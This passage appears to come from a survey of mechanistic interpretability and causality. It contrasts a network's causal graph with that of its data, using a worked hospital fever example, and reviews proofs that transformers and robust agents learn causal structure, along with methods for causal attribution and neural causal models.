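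Some researchers would abandon the search for a unique mechanism. Joshi and colleagues describe one such proposal, called pragmatic, which Nanda and colleagues made in 2025. Researchers would pick a measurable task that stands in for their real goal, such as detecting harmful requests, and judge an interpretability method by whether it helps with that task. This keeps them from relying on scores that look good but mean little, such as an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The proposal also reflects past successes, in which researchers used directions in activation space to make models refuse requests and used concepts extracted from a chess program to improve grandmasters' play.

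Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail at the real goal. They cite sparse-autoencoder probes that failed when the data changed. In the network with two equal inputs, for example, someone who attributes the output to x2 will predict it perfectly as long as the inputs agree, and will have no warning before they differ.

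*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* takes a less pragmatic position, holding that networks contain explanations researchers can extract and that how well an explanation fits a network is a well-defined question. Two explanations can still tie on a well-defined measure of fit. The counting model and the model with OR and AND both fit the XOR network perfectly when we copy the whole hidden layer.

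The two models agree on every input, so either can be used to predict the network's answers. The choice between them matters if we plan to overwrite h2, because the counting model does not predict what would happen. It is therefore worth narrowing the candidates to one when they would lead us to do different things. To do this, we can look for an input or an intervention on which they disagree, and run the network to see which is right.

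## The network's causal graph and the causal graph of its data

We can settle a disagreement about what causes a network's output by running the network. Causation in the world its data describe is a separate question, and the answers to the two questions can seem to contradict each other.

Suppose a hospital has records of 400 patients. A disease is present in 100 of them, and 90 of those have a fever. Of the 300 patients without the disease, 30 have a fever. So 75% of the 120 patients with a fever have the disease, compared with 3.6% of the other 280. A network trained on these records takes x, which is 1 for a patient with a fever and 0 otherwise, and outputs the probability of disease:

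y = 0.036 + 0.714·x

Inside the network, the fever causes the prediction. In the patient, the disease causes the fever. These arrows seem to run in opposite directions only because it is tempting to label y "disease". But y is a prediction about the disease, and both arrows belong to one chain:

disease → fever → x → y

The network's causal graph is the last arrow of the chain, and the causal graph of the data is the first.

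| What happens to a patient with a fever | x | y | Chance that the patient has the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.75 | 75% |
| Somebody changes x to 0 | 0 | 0.036 | 75% |
| A drug lowers the fever and does nothing else | 0 | 0.036 | 75% |

An experiment on the network alone can produce only the first two values of y. It correctly shows that x causes y, but gives no evidence about whether lowering a fever helps the patient.

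In 2023, McGrath and colleagues wrote that it was "still not well understood" how far networks form causal models of their training data, and whether successful generalisation depends on such models. Researchers have since proved some links between a network's causal graph and that of its data, either by studying what training does to the network's weights or by asking what good decisions require.

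### Attention weights that encode the data's graph

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, study sequences generated from a causal graph that the network is not given. The graph's nodes are the positions in the sequence, and each has at most one parent, which must come earlier. The parent's token determines the probabilities for the child's token. These probabilities change from one sequence to the next, but the graph stays the same. The network has to predict a child of the last token.

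Take the graph 1 → 2, 3 → 4, 5 → 6 and the sequence A B C D A B A. The best guess is B, since both earlier children of an A were Bs. A transformer with two attention layers can find this answer as follows:

1. In the first layer, each token attends to its parent and copies it. Positions 2 and 6 now both record that their parent is an A.
2. In the second layer, the last token, A, attends to the positions whose parent is an A, and averages the tokens there. The result is B.

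If each token's parent is simply the token before it, this mechanism is an induction head.

Nichani and colleagues prove that training reaches this solution. After training on sequences of length T, every position that has a parent gives the parent all but about 1/T of its attention. This is because the training gradient for the attention from position i to position j reflects how much information the two tokens carry about each other. No earlier token carries more information about a child than its parent does, so attention to the parent grows fastest.

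The proof assumes unlimited data and covers a much simplified transformer with no MLPs. All but two blocks of its weights are fixed in advance, and training adjusts the first layer before the second. In experiments without the fixed blocks, two-layer transformers learned the same pattern. For graphs with several parents per position, Nichani and colleagues show that a transformer with one head for each parent could solve the task. Trained transformers did so in their experiments, but they leave the proof that training leads to this solution for later work.

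The direction of the arrows comes from the order of the tokens. A chain and its reversal are Markov equivalent, so only the rule that every parent comes earlier in the sequence distinguishes them. Real text doesn't follow this rule. A medical record may mention a fever before the diagnosis of influenza, although the disease came first. Attention from "influenza" back to "fever" would then carry information from "fever" to "influenza", which is the order of the record but the reverse of the causal arrow.

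The data's graph also differs from the network's own graph. The transformer has a route from every earlier position to every later one, regardless of the data, and only the attention weights show which routes matter. But a large attention weight doesn't always correspond to an arrow in the data's graph. A position without a parent spreads its attention evenly, so if position 2 has no parent, it still gives half its attention to position 1.

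In *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that the attention weights of a one-layer transformer, trained with a different objective, converge to the data's graph when nodes have several parents. With an ordinary measure of shared information, several heads may learn the same parent. Their objective prevents this by linking each head to a different parent's effect on the child. However, the model outputs its attention pattern and never predicts a token, so the result shows that one can train attention to recover a graph, but not that language models do so when they learn to predict text.

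In deeper transformers, attention weights are a poor guide, because each position soon contains a mixture of information from many others. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, use gradients instead. They train a transformer to forecast several quantities over time, and measure how strongly each forecast responds to small changes in each past value. They prove that one quantity directly causes another after a given delay exactly when

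E[(∂ log p(child now | the past) / ∂(parent's past value))²] > 0

The proof requires the faithfulness condition, no hidden causes that create misleading dependences, no effects within a single time step, and a record long enough to include every parent. Under these assumptions, the past values that help predict a quantity are its causes. The theorem therefore applies to any model that predicts well enough, as the paper acknowledges, and it concerns the model's outputs rather than its internal mechanism. In the hospital example, a fever recorded on Monday helps predict a diagnosis on Tuesday. The disease was already present on Monday but unrecorded, so the gradient would be positive even though fever doesn't cause the disease.

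A transformer can also calculate a causal graph without having learned it. *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (October 2026) shows how a single set of weights can carry out an existing causal discovery algorithm on any dataset up to a certain number of variables. On synthetic data and seven published benchmark graphs, the transformer produced the same graphs as the original algorithm, including its mistakes. The network's mechanism is then the algorithm, and the data's causal graph appears only in its output, which may be wrong.

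### What robust decisions require

If the hospital gives every patient a drug that lowers fevers, the network will predict a 3.6% chance of disease for each. If the disease causes the fever, the true rate is still 25%. But if the fever causes the disease, the drug reduces the rate to 3.6%, and the network is right. The 400 records fit both graphs, so nobody could learn from them alone how to adjust the prediction.

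*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) turns this observation into a theorem about agents, meaning systems that make decisions in pursuit of a goal. The theorem covers only distribution shifts caused by interventions, where a distribution shift is a change that makes new data differ from the training data. The agent is told which shift has occurred but cannot retrain. The paper proves that an agent making good decisions under enough of these shifts must have learned an approximate causal model.

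The proof works by inferring the model from the agent's decisions. We can do the same for the hospital, if we assume that no hidden cause affects both the fever and the disease. Suppose an agent decides whether to scan each patient. It gains 9 points for scanning a patient who has the disease and loses 1 point for scanning one who doesn't, so a scan is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 10%.

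- **Finding the arrow.** We tell the agent that a drug has suppressed every fever. If the disease causes the fever, the agent should scan everybody, because the probability is 25%. If the fever causes the disease, it should scan nobody, because the probability is 3.6%. A good agent's choice therefore reveals the direction of the arrow.
- **Finding the probability.** Suppose the agent scans everybody. We now tell it that a treatment has also cured each patient with probability p, and gradually raise p. The probability of disease is 0.25(1 − p), which reaches 10% when p = 0.6. An observer who sees the agent stop scanning at that point can calculate the original rate as 0.1/(1 − 0.6) = 25%.

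*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains why the argument extends to larger graphs. To keep achieving its goal when the world changes, an agent has to know how the immediate causes of success work, how the causes of those causes work, and so on back through the graph.

Richens and Everitt show that, for almost all decision tasks that meet their assumptions, the best decisions under every mixture of these interventions determine the graph and the probabilities of everything that affects the outcome. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes how much the outcome varies but not its average. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best, the recovered model has errors proportional to the shortfall and may lack weak arrows. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to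 make good decisions under such interventions.

The theorem's main weakness is that it requires so much robustness. The agent has to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including those it cannot observe, and no finite set of tests could cover all the mixtures of these interventions. An agent that copes with fewer shifts may have learned only part of the graph, and good performance on a few unfamiliar datasets is weak evidence that a network has learned what causes what.

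### Extensions to other agents and goals

The original theorem excludes agents whose actions change the things that determine success, such as a robot in a factory. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to such agents. It also gives conditions under which one robust agent's decisions are enough to work out the full causal model, and from it the best decisions for other agents in the same environment.

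An agent may also have to pursue new goals in an environment that stays the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this, too, requires a predictive model of the environment. To recover the model, they offer the agent choices between two incompatible goals, such as getting a particular result in at most 6 of 20 attempts or in more than 6. They vary this cutoff, and the number at which a competent agent switches its choice shows roughly how probable the result is.

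If P is the true probability of a result, the error in the recovered value is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the largest number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the error is at most 0.1. An agent that only ever pursues immediate results need not have learned anything about these probabilities.

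Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply. The recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer sequences of sub-goals.

An agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue different goals than to be robust to shifts. If two variables in an environment change in the same time step, such as fever and disease, an agent can plan perfectly by predicting their joint values, without knowing which causes the other. It would need to know the causal direction after an intervention on one of them, because the intervention can break the old relationship.

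Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves similar results for agents that do well only on average and may choose at random. If an agent sees only part of its environment, its memory has to distinguish between histories that call for different predictions. Nayebi also shows that one can recover the effects of the agent's actions but generally not the counterfactuals. As with the two models of the survey, models that agree about every intervention can still differ on the counterfactuals. The effects of each action determine the counterfactuals only when the environment is deterministic.

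### Why behaviour does not locate the model

None of these proofs is about the agent's internal structure. Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. A phone book sorted by name is equivalent in the same sense to one sorted by number, since both contain the same information in a different order. Likewise, a policy could contain the same information as a causal model without being organized like one.

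The hospital agent might store the arrow from disease to fever and calculate each decision from it, or it might look up each decision in a detailed table of shifts and symptoms. The decisions would be the same, so we would recover the same causal model in either case, but only the first agent would have a part that corresponds to the arrow.

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. They consider it an advantage to work from the policy, because their method then applies even when a company keeps a network's weights private. However, the method doesn't help interpretability researchers identify which activations to examine.

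Finding the model inside a network takes a different kind of experiment, such as a 2022 study by Li and colleagues that Richens and Everitt cite. It examined a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from the network's activations. When they changed the activations that encoded the board, the predicted moves changed to match, even for boards outside the training distribution. This is good evidence that the network uses a representation of the board. Knowing how each move changes the board is further knowledge, though, and Richens and colleagues distinguish a representation of states from a model that predicts how they change.

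They also warn that such experiments risk circular reasoning, because assuming that behaviour will adapt consistently when the encoded state changes is nearly the same as assuming a causal model from the start. The warning applies less when the researcher tests for consistent adaptation and could have found none.

### When one input causes another

The world's causal graph also matters when we ask which inputs caused a prediction. Suppose the inputs of the XOR network are facts about the world, and x1 causes x2, so x2 always has the same value as x1. The current input is (1, 1), so y is 0.

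| Change | New input | New y |
|---|---|---|
| Set x1 to 0 in the network only | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Set x1 to 0 in the world, so that x2 follows | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Set x2 to 0 in the network only | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Set x2 to 0 in the world | (1, 0) | 1 |

Changing x1 alone affects the output, but changing x1 and letting the variables it causes change too does not. For x2, both interventions give the same result. x1 and x2 have the same role in the network's formulas, so the difference comes entirely from the causal graph of the data.

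We can test whether the network uses x1 by changing x1 alone. To find out what the network would have predicted if x1 had been different in the world, we should also let x2 change in response. Many methods that assign credit to input features treat the features as independent, then present the answer to the first question as if it also answered the second.

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* attaches a causal model of the inputs to the network. That model's equations show why, in the loan example, negative cash flow counts as a cause only if one holds unsecured exposure fixed. Exposure depends on cash flow, on whether the applicant has a guarantor, and on a background factor u:

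exposure = (negative cash flow AND no guarantor) XOR u

For this applicant, u is 1 and there is no guarantor. Removing the negative cash flow changes exposure from 0 to 1, and the rating stays high. Oddly, a healthier cash flow increases exposure, but only because the model combines the background factor using XOR. The explanation of the network's rating therefore depends on which equation we choose, even though the network stays the same.

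The paper also examines a network that selects US households receiving food assistance for checks on their benefits. The researchers built the causal model of the inputs from the programme's regulations. Treating the inputs as independent instead raised the median number of causes per decision from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious according to the causal model. In tests on artificial data, the same simplification recovered only 33% of the true minimal causes. Most of the causes it reported could change the prediction but included more features than necessary.

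These figures measure disagreement with a causal model that the method assumes. If the model of the inputs is wrong, the method will still find every cause the model implies, including some that are wrong. The researchers keep the two parts separate because the network may have learned some dependences among its inputs without representing them as causal mechanisms.

### Networks built to follow a stated graph

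One can also build a network around a causal graph from the start. A neural causal model is a structural causal model in which each variable's function is a separate neural network. For the graph disease → fever, one network generates the disease from random noise, and another generates the fever from the disease and more noise. Setting the fever cannot change the disease, because the model never uses the fever to calculate it.

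This guarantee doesn't establish that the model's graph is right. We could build another neural causal model with the arrow from fever to disease, and train both until they reproduce the 400 records perfectly. If we then suppress every fever, the first model gives a disease rate of 25% and the second gives 3.6%. Each follows its stated graph exactly, and their fit to the records can't show which graph is right. The builder has to choose the graph using experiments or knowledge of medicine.

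A doctor who wants to predict the disease from a fever also has to use such a model backwards. One way is to generate many patients, keep those with a fever, and calculate the fraction who have the disease, which is 75%. The fever is then the input and the probability of disease is the output, as in the original classifier. The part of a model that generates patients can therefore follow the world's causal arrows, from disease to fever, while the procedure for diagnosis goes from fever to disease.

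Causal concept graph models, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, apply a similar idea to prediction. They follow the arrows of a DAG to calculate concepts that people can understand, such as "fever", and the final answer. The graph is part of the model, so its arrows show which concepts the model uses to calculate which others. A user can correct a concept and see which later concepts and answers change. Meherab and colleagues instead fitted their similarly named causal concept graphs to the activations of a language model that was already trained.

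The direction of those arrows affects how the model responds to a correction. Suppose the model has missed a patient's fever, and a doctor changes the fever concept from 0 to 1. If the arrow runs from fever to disease, the predicted probability of disease rises, as it should when the doctor supplies new evidence. If the arrow runs from disease to fever, the correction acts as an intervention on the fever and leaves the prediction for the disease unchanged. The second graph has the correct causal direction for the patient, but the first gives the doctor a more useful response, unless the model can also infer causes from evidence.
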